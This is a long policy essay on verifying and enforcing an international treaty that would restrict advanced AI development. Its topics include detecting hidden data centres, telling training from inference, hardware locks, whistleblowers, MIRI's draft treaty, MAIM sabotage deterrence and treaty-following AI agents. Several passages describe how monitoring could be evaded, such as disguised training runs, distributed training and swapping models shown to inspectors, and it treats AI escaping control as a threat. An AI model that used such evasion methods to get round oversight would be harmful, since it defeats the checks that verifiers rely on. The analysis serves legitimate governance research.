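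The 10-megawatt figure rests on one test of a computer program that searched satellite images. In the sample, the program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have better images and other sources to compare them with.

Deliberate concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to other methods, because a state could build underground or disguise the site as another kind of plant. But unusual construction requires specialist contractors, which increases the number of people who might reveal the project.

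Electricity records have similar limits. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. That is probably an undercount, but investigators could still examine them one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run steadily day and night, as data centres do. Investigators can read the records only if the electricity company cooperates, which a cheating government could prevent.

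### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors could begin visiting declared sites immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. It is harder to find out what the chips are computing. This matters because a treaty might allow companies to keep running existing AI systems for their customers (inference) while banning large training runs on the same machines.

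Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could tell training from inference by measuring power use if a government was trying to fool them. The more recent *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among declared inference. The method caught most of the disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise the researchers could devise, about one run in seven escaped detection for the first day, but reaching the same result took 93% more computing, so a cheat would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as long. A determined government might find a better disguise, and the method doesn't work at a site without a meter.

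Inspectors could also rerun random samples of an operator's declared work on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared work accounted for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. But if inspectors couldn't account for 5% of the chips' time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator would have the equivalent of 5,000 chips to use as it liked.

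Another option is to restrict communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a very slow link to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that the barrier doesn't have to be perfect. At 5 kilobits per second, it would take more than three years to copy out a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training).

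If all of these methods left too much doubt, the operator could switch the chips off and inspectors could check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last resort. The owner would then be unable to use the chips for legal work either.

All of this would expose valuable secrets unless the parties limited what inspectors could learn. Baker and colleagues propose sealed computers that would examine a company's models and code and report little more than whether it was complying. If they worked, they would come close to being like the harmless inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's model, who learn only whether a state is arming. But they wouldn't hide the locations of data centres, which an enemy could then attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Those two countries could retaliate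 against an attack, but after the strikes on Iran, a weaker state might be less willing to take the risk.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

The parties could attach a device to each AI chip to check it directly, instead of watching it from outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor that would sit beside the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could record what the chip was running and sign the record with a secret key, so that inspectors would know it was genuine. It could also block forbidden work or prevent the chip from connecting to too many others. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

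Neither side would trust a device that the other had designed alone, since it could contain a hidden way to spy on the chip or switch it off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could agree on an open design and justify each choice to one another. Or each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of finding a bad one if the batch contained 1,000 bad devices, and a 95% chance if it contained 3,000.

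Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a government that owned the chips would have far more money and time. Existing AI chips might also need replacing, and 4 million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chip would avoid some of that expense because engineers could add them to existing machines.

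Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that use the devices only for verification from agreements that lock the chips to a set of rules. In the repeated game, this difference affects how quickly a state can respond to cheating. If the devices only report, a state that catches its rival cheating can restart its own programme at once. If they lock the chips, it may first have to find other chips or get permission to change the rules, so a rival that had secretly obtained unlocked chips would keep its lead for longer.

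If each period again lasts three months and δ is 0.9, the honest state must be racing again within six periods, or eighteen months, after the cheating starts. It has all eighteen months to discover the cheating if it can restart immediately, but only six months if it needs a year to unlock or replace its chips.

But locks also make cheating harder, because a government can't cheat with the chips in its declared data centres without breaking the guarantees. Otherwise it would need a separate, hidden supply, which would probably be smaller. The parties could agree in advance that the locks would open after a proven breach. They would then have to decide who judges the proof, because a cheating government with a veto could keep its rivals' chips locked.

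### People who might talk

Large AI projects have involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many builders, suppliers and maintenance workers.

A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. As a rough illustration, suppose that each person has a 0.5% chance per year of exposing the project, independently of the others. A project with 300 people then has a 78% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 people has a 22% chance. Exposure takes an average of about eight months for the larger project and four years for the smaller. Nobody knows the real chance for a secret AI project, and people who work under close surveillance don't decide independently. The Soviet biological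 weapons programme was large, but it ran for 14 years under the ban on such weapons before a senior defector exposed it.

Governments could try to make detection more likely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for checking a ban on AI research, many of which depend on people. Governments could reward informers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to informers and their families. A Soviet scientist who wanted to expose Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, had no such reward or promise of asylum.

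Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at chemical plants. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another under questioning. But lie detectors aren't reliable enough to show who is lying, and a researcher whose government is listening has good reason to keep to the story. The convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member has ever used that right, so an AI treaty couldn't count on governments to use a similar one.

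Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspect's cooperation by following payments, intercepting messages and recruiting insiders. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But one government's secret evidence may not convince others, as happened with the United States' allies in the disputes that Roberts described.

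AI may weaken all of these methods. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might defect. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be needed to run the organisation and maintain the machines. They also suggest requiring AI systems to report violations, although a government could remove that requirement from its own copies.

### What is ready now

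| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Usable at short notice | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | Physical inspections of data centres |
| Still needs development | Chip security features, devices that read data between chips, power and other sensors | Most other methods, including trusted computers for rerunning work |
| Time needed | An order of work, but no date: pilots, then attempts to break the system, then manufacture | Years for most methods, but under two years to design and test one kind of hardware guarantee |
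| Size of project | Thousands of advanced chips working for several months | Possibly sites with about 5,000 chips, since several could work together |

The two studies agree that governments could begin with methods that rely on people and add technical ones later, and that the technical methods aren't yet strong enough to withstand a capable government. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: chip security features, devices that read traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer could eventually catch a violation without the others. Having several would help if one failed, but Baker and colleagues are judging systems that mostly don't exist yet.

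Progress on hardware guarantees also depends on money. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in funding for 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work after an announcement in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of the chips. Governments that wanted a treaty could easily spend more, but each side would still want years of testing before it relied on the devices.

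### Smaller and scattered projects

It is harder to tell whether a cheat could succeed with a project too small for these methods to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four published proposals for AI agreements would limit the number of operations used in training. The limit is 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft, the strictest of the four, 10^25 in another proposal, and 10^27 in the other two. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit if every H100 chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

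| Hidden cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A cluster small enough to escape satellites could therefore break MIRI's limit in less than a week. But companies have already trained models with more than 10^24 operations, and none has given its owner lasting dominance. MIRI chose a low limit so that a cheater would have to go far beyond it to build a system that could. If such a system needed 10^27 operations, a cheater with 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to train it.

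The amount of computing required will fall as researchers find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, though the true figure could be between five and fourteen months. At that rate, the cheat with 10,000 chips could wait two years and then finish in one year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount needed falls. Baker and colleagues agree that verification probably can't prevent a given level of capability indefinitely, but they think it could allow time to prepare defences.

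This is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computing. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the halving time would stretch from eight months to almost seven years, and the cheat would gain little by waiting.

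But research is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two leading language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher accepts that no known method could find every cluster of that size. In his talk, he called the research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

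Scher replies that small experiments aren't enough. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, and some of the most important improvements have shown their full benefit only in big training runs. A secret team would therefore have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to find. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do such work, so governments could also watch many of them. Neither limit is certain to last, since researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing slows progress, and AI systems could soon do more of the work.

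A cheat could also spread one large training run over many small sites. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, described a Google DeepMind method that cut the communication needed between sites about a hundredfold while training models with billions of parameters. If such methods keep improving, inspectors can't rely on finding one enormous building. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips, because a scattered project needs as many as a concentrated one. The links MIRI proposes, which carry only a few kilobits per second, would still block the DeepMind method, because it needs far more than that even after the hundredfold cut.

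Spreading secret training across more sites requires more purchases and more staff, and creates more places where something can go wrong. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that inspectors who find one site may get evidence that exposes the rest, and that investigators can look for split purchases much as banks look for money laundering. It accepts that none of these tools alone would stop a determined state. If AI could be trained on thousands of ordinary consumer computers, tracking AI chips would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to depend on informers and intelligence.

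Permitted civilian work could also hide secret development. A company might say that its researchers were making an existing model cheaper to run when they were really making it more capable. Scher proposes that AI tools review all the code at such companies and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. The parties would have to trust that the tools had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked the tools. The parties could also station full-time inspectors at these companies, as the United States has done at its nuclear power stations since 1978. But no boundary between permitted and forbidden research will be as clear as a limit on the size of a training run.

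### How long would cheating go unseen?

A large training run at a declared and well-monitored site could be detected within days. This estimate comes from experiments with power meters, and no government has yet tried to defeat such a system. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would probably be discovered within months, and perhaps during construction, as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was. Finding a carefully concealed site with around 10,000 chips could plausibly take either months or years. A smaller site might go undiscovered until an insider talked.

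In the repeated game, a fairly patient government kept the treaty only if it expected cheating to be discovered within about eighteen months, or sooner if cheating offered a good chance of winning outright. The larger projects would probably be discovered in time, but the smallest might not be. A small project also progresses slowly, so the treaty might survive a longer delay in detecting it. On the assumptions in the table, 10,000 hidden chips could do less than a fifth of a 10^27-operation training run in eighteen months.

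That comparison depends on how much computing a decisive system would need, which nobody knows. If it needed only 10^25 operations, the same cluster could train it in a month, probably before satellites or informers found the cluster. The pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain by a factor of almost three even for past models, and automated research could speed it up. The detection lag is at least as uncertain, because published studies can't include what intelligence agencies can see or what they would miss.

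## Proposals for enforcing an AI treaty

Discovering a secret AI project early does little good if the governments that find it do nothing. According to Premise 5, they would do nothing because punishing a great power would harm their own interests too much. Several writers have tried to design a response that governments would carry out.

### A treaty led by two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead it, because neither could gain much time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple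 of years.

The halt would therefore have to reach every country, but Scher and colleagues don't think every country would have to sign. Because few companies make AI chips and the machines that produce them, a coalition that controlled these companies' sales could stop outsiders from buying new chips. It could also offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on holdouts. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join on these terms, and think the coalition could suppress dangerous work in the rest.

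The coalition would need Taiwan and the Netherlands from the start, because TSMC and ASML are based there. Recruiting them may not be hard, since the Dutch government has already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. But an embargo does nothing about chips a country already owns, which members would have to find through intelligence work.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
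| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a declared, monitored data centre |
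| Making AI chips | Allowed only in a monitored factory |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Controlled or banned |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Breaking the 10^24 training limit sooner would require a larger cluster, and an undeclared cluster of that size is a violation whatever it computes. Baruch's plan would have made nuclear cheating easy to recognise in the same way.

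Under the proposed treaty, companies could keep running their existing AI systems in declared data centres. Each member would therefore still have chips it could use for forbidden work if it openly broke the treaty. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories instead. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give the others far longer to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of present-day AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the treaty to make up for the shorter warning time.

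The draft treaty doesn't require the two leading powers, the United States and China, to trust each other or the treaty's staff. Each would run its own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. But the two countries would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, so the draft keeps the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

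*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council that would approve inspections by majority vote, so no country could block one alone. Smaller countries could then outvote the United States or China, which might make both less willing to sign.

### From sanctions to air strikes

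If the Executive Council in MIRI's draft finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". But the council decides unanimously, so a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own agreement. Article XII therefore lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The council reviews the action afterwards.

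Except in an emergency, a member must first try milder measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The attack must be proportionate and must not aim to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop.

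These limits address a problem the United States created in Iraq, where Saddam had little reason to think disarming would make him safe. A government that knows exactly what would end an attack has more reason to comply, if it believes the attacker.

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one happens. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a properly limited action. That promise would be no more enforceable than their original promise to keep the treaty, and a government whose data centre had just been bombed would be under heavy pressure at home to retaliate.

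Withdrawal would be much harder than under the nuclear treaties. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and remain subject to Article XII afterwards. These terms would stop a country from leaving in order to race, but they would also weaken the penalty that seems to have sustained past arms treaties. A state that caught its rival cheating couldn't lawfully restart its own programme without first giving up the means to do so.

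The United States and China would still have their chips on their own soil, so either could ignore the withdrawal rule. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might consider abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. Their draft relies mostly on both governments' fear of the technology and ability to check on each other to keep the two countries compliant. The threat of force is more plausible against a smaller country whose leaders don't fear the technology.

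### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote that "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They expect great powers to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance. Governments that know their own projects are vulnerable should therefore be deterred from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

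Under MAIM, a state would act before a rival finished its project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The state might begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the main criticisms of MAIM. They say its simplest form needs no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They also think a government is unlikely to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. MAIM could therefore lead to a treaty as well as replace one.

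It also offers an answer to premise 5. A country that sabotages a rival's project protects itself, so it has less reason to wait for others to do it. Covert sabotage costs far less than a war, and cyber agencies already prepare such operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, whereas in an ordinary race each tries to slow only the other. All this depends on whether governments could tell when to act and whether acting would work.

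### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge their rivals' progress in AI. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much. American intelligence had probably followed Chinese AI for about a decade, yet senior officials said they were surprised by the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, at many laboratories at once. A government that learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it, so the rival has reason to refuse access.

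A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid, and intelligence analysts identify 90% of the real ones but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. A government that attacked on every alarm would then hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side decides to attack first because it expects to be attacked if its rival believes it is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would help, because it encourages governments to discuss what they would tolerate and to accept inspections.

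Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage would give a government leverage to demand inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs good information about its rival to make a believable threat, but it is supposed to use the threat to get that information. The government could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI until its rival admitted inspectors. But states usually resist such blackmail, and the threat would be more likely to start a war.

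The governments would also need a red line, the point at which a project would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks proposes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Some researchers think the process could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. It could also begin gradually, with AI systems doing a little more of the work on each new model, so that no single step seemed to justify sabotage.

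Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give the process months or years. They also think a red line can work without being exact. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and although they never defined "sufficiently", nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, and the United States could decide how to respond afterwards, whereas under MAIM a government would have to recognise the threat and respond before the damage was done.

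Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. Governments can observe both more easily. This would also prevent a good deal of useful AI development, a drawback that MIRI accepts in its draft treaty and that MAIM is meant to avoid.

### Would sabotage stop a great power?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy targets. The largest data centres give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from research.

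Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not end them. Developers monitor training runs and save copies of the model along the way, so after an attack they can return to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. If a data centre lost 11% of its chips, a training run would take about 12% longer. Abecassis has also watched war games in which the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other's projects. Even air strikes never stopped AI development in those games, though he notes that he has seen only a few.

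*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the projects would need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but not so much that a rival government couldn't watch and sabotage them. That balance would be hard to maintain because companies and governments have strong reasons to keep improving their security. If they made cyberattacks and covert sabotage ineffective, only missile strikes would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

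Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing an AI programme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the state loses the programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well try. Iklé had made the same point about treaties under which the only response to a breach was to restore the old balance.

Suppose that a successful project would be worth 20 times what it costs, and that a state would lose only its investment if the project failed. The state should try unless it expects sabotage to work at least 95% of the time. If rivals would also penalize a failed attempt by five times the project's cost, the figure falls to 76%. The penalty could be economic, so a government that can only partly disrupt a rival's project may still deter it by adding sanctions.

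Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if it didn't prevent a rival from seeking dominance. The threat might steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, such as handing AI research over to AI systems. A rival that continued anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response.

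Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim of a cyberattack may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is behind it. Elsewhere, though, they say a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't serve that purpose, and the victim might not even realise it was attacked.

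The attacks could also escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. They think an unregulated race would make this more likely than MAIM would.

Other writers at RAND would rather reduce the advantage of getting advanced AI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends greater resilience to deter AI-fuelled conflict. A country that could withstand its rival getting the technology first would have less reason to attack, and its rival would have less to gain by cheating. Nobody knows whether any preparation would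 be enough against a superintelligence.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of covert sabotage is more credible against the United States or China than the threat of missile strikes. Each could plausibly sabotage the other's data centres in secret, but this would probably only slow a project down. Missile strikes might do more damage, but the attacker would risk nuclear war.

### Threatening a nuclear-armed state

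Yudkowsky thinks governments should accept the risk of enforcing an AI treaty by force and announce in advance that they will do so. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he compares treaty enforcement to tax law, since people who know the rules can pay their taxes and never face force. He wants the force behind an AI treaty to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He opposes violence by individuals and argues that it couldn't save the world anyway, because other companies and researchers would continue developing AI.

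Yudkowsky's hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. If North Korea refused, the two countries should carry out the threat. He doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would expect to end up worse off, but he doesn't think the possibility should stop the attack.

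He wants the warning to be blunt because vague ones have failed. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read polite British diplomatic messages as conciliatory. Saddam may have similarly misjudged how America would respond to his invasion of Kuwait.

Critics doubt that a blunt warning would be enough. They argue that governments often announce firm commitments, then partly back down and call the result a success, so rivals would expect the same again. Critics add that AI researchers disagree about the danger, so a leader can easily believe that winning the race would bring lasting power. By the time the evidence settled the question, it might be too late for a treaty.

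Defenders of the treaty reply that past timidity is a poor guide, because no government saw those crises as a threat to all human life. Western governments held back from fighting Russia over Ukraine, but they didn't think the invasion would kill everyone in their own countries. Domestic laws are also enforced unevenly, and few people think a country should do without them.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. A government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence with present methods would be suicide. If the leaders of several major powers believed this, they would keep the treaty for their own sake. A sceptical leader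 elsewhere would probably not want to test their resolve.

This is a good answer for leaders who share the belief, but force would be needed against those who don't. A frightened government would have to use threats to restrain one that isn't frightened. Such a threat is believable against a small country, but less so if American or Chinese leaders lose their fear after signing, because the other side would then have to threaten a great power.

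The more dangerous the enforcer's leaders think a data centre is, the more risk of nuclear war they can accept to strike it. As a rough calculation, suppose they consider nuclear war and an uncontrolled superintelligence equally bad. They should order a strike only if it lowers the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. If they see a 10% chance that the data centre will lead to disaster and expect a strike to halve that chance, they can accept up to 5 percentage points of added risk of nuclear war. If they see a 90% chance, they can accept up to 45 points.

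A strike on North Korea might meet the first test, but a strike on the United States or China probably wouldn't, because the risk of nuclear war would be higher and either country could resume the work in other data centres. Only leaders who were nearly as certain as Yudkowsky would have reason to attack a great power, and they would have to convince that power of their certainty.

Critics also object that a flawed treaty would be worse than none. The most cautious companies would obey it while secretive governments kept developing AI, as the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. But a treaty would also slow the cheaters. A hidden project with 10,000 chips has a hundredth of the computing power of an open one with a million, and it can't freely hire researchers or buy equipment.

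People disagree about enforcement partly because they disagree about which danger from AI is greater. If the main danger is that a hostile government gets ahead, even slow cheating could be disastrous while others stand still. But a treaty that slows the fastest projects can help even if someone cheats, if the main danger is that any superintelligence would escape control.

### Shutting the cheat out

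The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in 2011 that international law often works without force by denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation. They called this outcasting. For example, the World Trade Organization authorises members to withdraw trade benefits from a country that breaks its rules, and the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-damaging substances with countries that haven't joined.

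The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website applies the same idea to AI. Under its first article, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to a superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A country outside the treaty would lose the right to use such chips for permitted work such as medical research, as well as for training large models.

Losing access to foreign chips and AI systems could be a serious penalty for a country that depends on them. The United States and China are harder to exclude. American companies design the leading chips, and many other countries depend on the United States for trade or protection, so shutting it out might hurt them more than tolerating a violation. China makes some of its own AI chips, and American export controls already deny it many of the best foreign ones, so other countries have less to withhold. The treaty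 could restore China's access, giving it something to lose, but its government would then have to trust the United States to keep supplying it.

Denying chips also takes time to work against a country that already has plenty. A million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 operations in about a month, so a great power with that many could finish a very large training run before it missed a delivery. Denial would work faster if chips needed regular permission to keep running, or if members kept some of their chips in other countries. Each government would then be partly vulnerable to the others. The ABM Treaty similarly left both superpowers open to nuclear retaliation. Neither had to trust the other's good intentions, but each had to believe that the other wouldn't exploit this vulnerability unless provoked.

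### Racing again

The parties could instead agree that proof of a serious breach releases the others from their limits. As the repeated game showed, this threat can be believable even against a great power, because the victim loses nothing by carrying it out. This penalty depends less on the violator being weak than the other penalties here do.

A treaty enforced by the threat of withdrawal would have to let members keep their chips when they leave, whereas MIRI's draft treaty requires them to give up their chips first. A state that complied would also have to judge the evidence of cheating for itself, so that the accused state couldn't veto the finding. This makes false alarms more dangerous, because one mistaken accusation could restart the AI race.

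The parties could limit the damage from a breach by allowing a partial response. If one country secretly trained a model with 10^25 operations, the other could raise its own limit to 10^25 and stop there. The country that cheated would lose its advantage, and both could later return to the old limit. This would work only if the honest state could tell roughly how far its rival had exceeded the limit. Many small breaches might also move both countries towards the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

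Fear of extinction weakens the threat to resume racing if a rival breaks the treaty. A government that thinks the danger is moderate may prefer racing to being left behind, so its threat is believable. A government that is sure any superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by joining a rival in building one, so its threat to race is not believable, although its threat to bomb the rival's data centre becomes more so. Two governments with very different views of the danger might therefore need different penalties to restrain each other.

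MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty suggests reaching the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by sharing limited information. Later they would warn each other before major training runs and jointly test ways to check limits. They would accept binding restrictions only after that. Either country could stop at any stage before giving up much, so it would lose little by carrying out a threat to stop, and the threat would be easy to believe. However, AI development would continue through the early stages.

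### AI agents that obey treaties

Researchers at LawAI have proposed treaty-following AI, which are agents that states would design to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. This might address the commitment problem, because a government can normally change its mind after signing, but these agents would keep refusing unless someone altered or replaced them.

AI agents that refuse work the treaty forbids would matter more as governments came to depend on them. If AI systems did most AI research and all of them refused forbidden work, a secret project would need human researchers, who are slower and might reveal it. A country that rented its agents from abroad would find the restriction hard to remove, especially if the supplier kept the underlying model on its own computers.

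The United States and China can train their own agents, so either could secretly keep an unrestricted copy, retrain a compliant one, or show inspectors one version and use another. Today's training methods also can't guarantee that a system will always obey a rule, and the two governments might disagree about what the treaty requires in a new situation. Before relying on the agents, each government would want to inspect the other's models and confirm which ones were running on which chips. A government that allowed this would already be accepting most of the inspections an ordinary treaty needs.

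## The AI commitments made so far and how they have fared

No government has yet promised another to limit how powerful an AI system it or its companies may build, so the schemes for enforcing such a promise have never been tried. But governments and companies have made smaller promises about AI, and their conduct since is the only direct evidence of how they treat promises about AI.

| Commitment | Who made it | Legally binding? | What others can check |
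|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Signatories include Britain, the EU and the United States | Yes, once a state ratifies | Members' own reports |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | United States and China | No | Nothing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | No | Nothing |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions, November 2026 | United States and China, according to American officials | No published text | Nothing announced |
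| Promise to pause without adequate safeguards, dropped February 2026 | Anthropic | No | Mainly the company's own reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | No | Outside auditors |

### What the binding treaty leaves out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Members promise that the AI systems they use will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention contains no sanctions, and members report to one another on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation.

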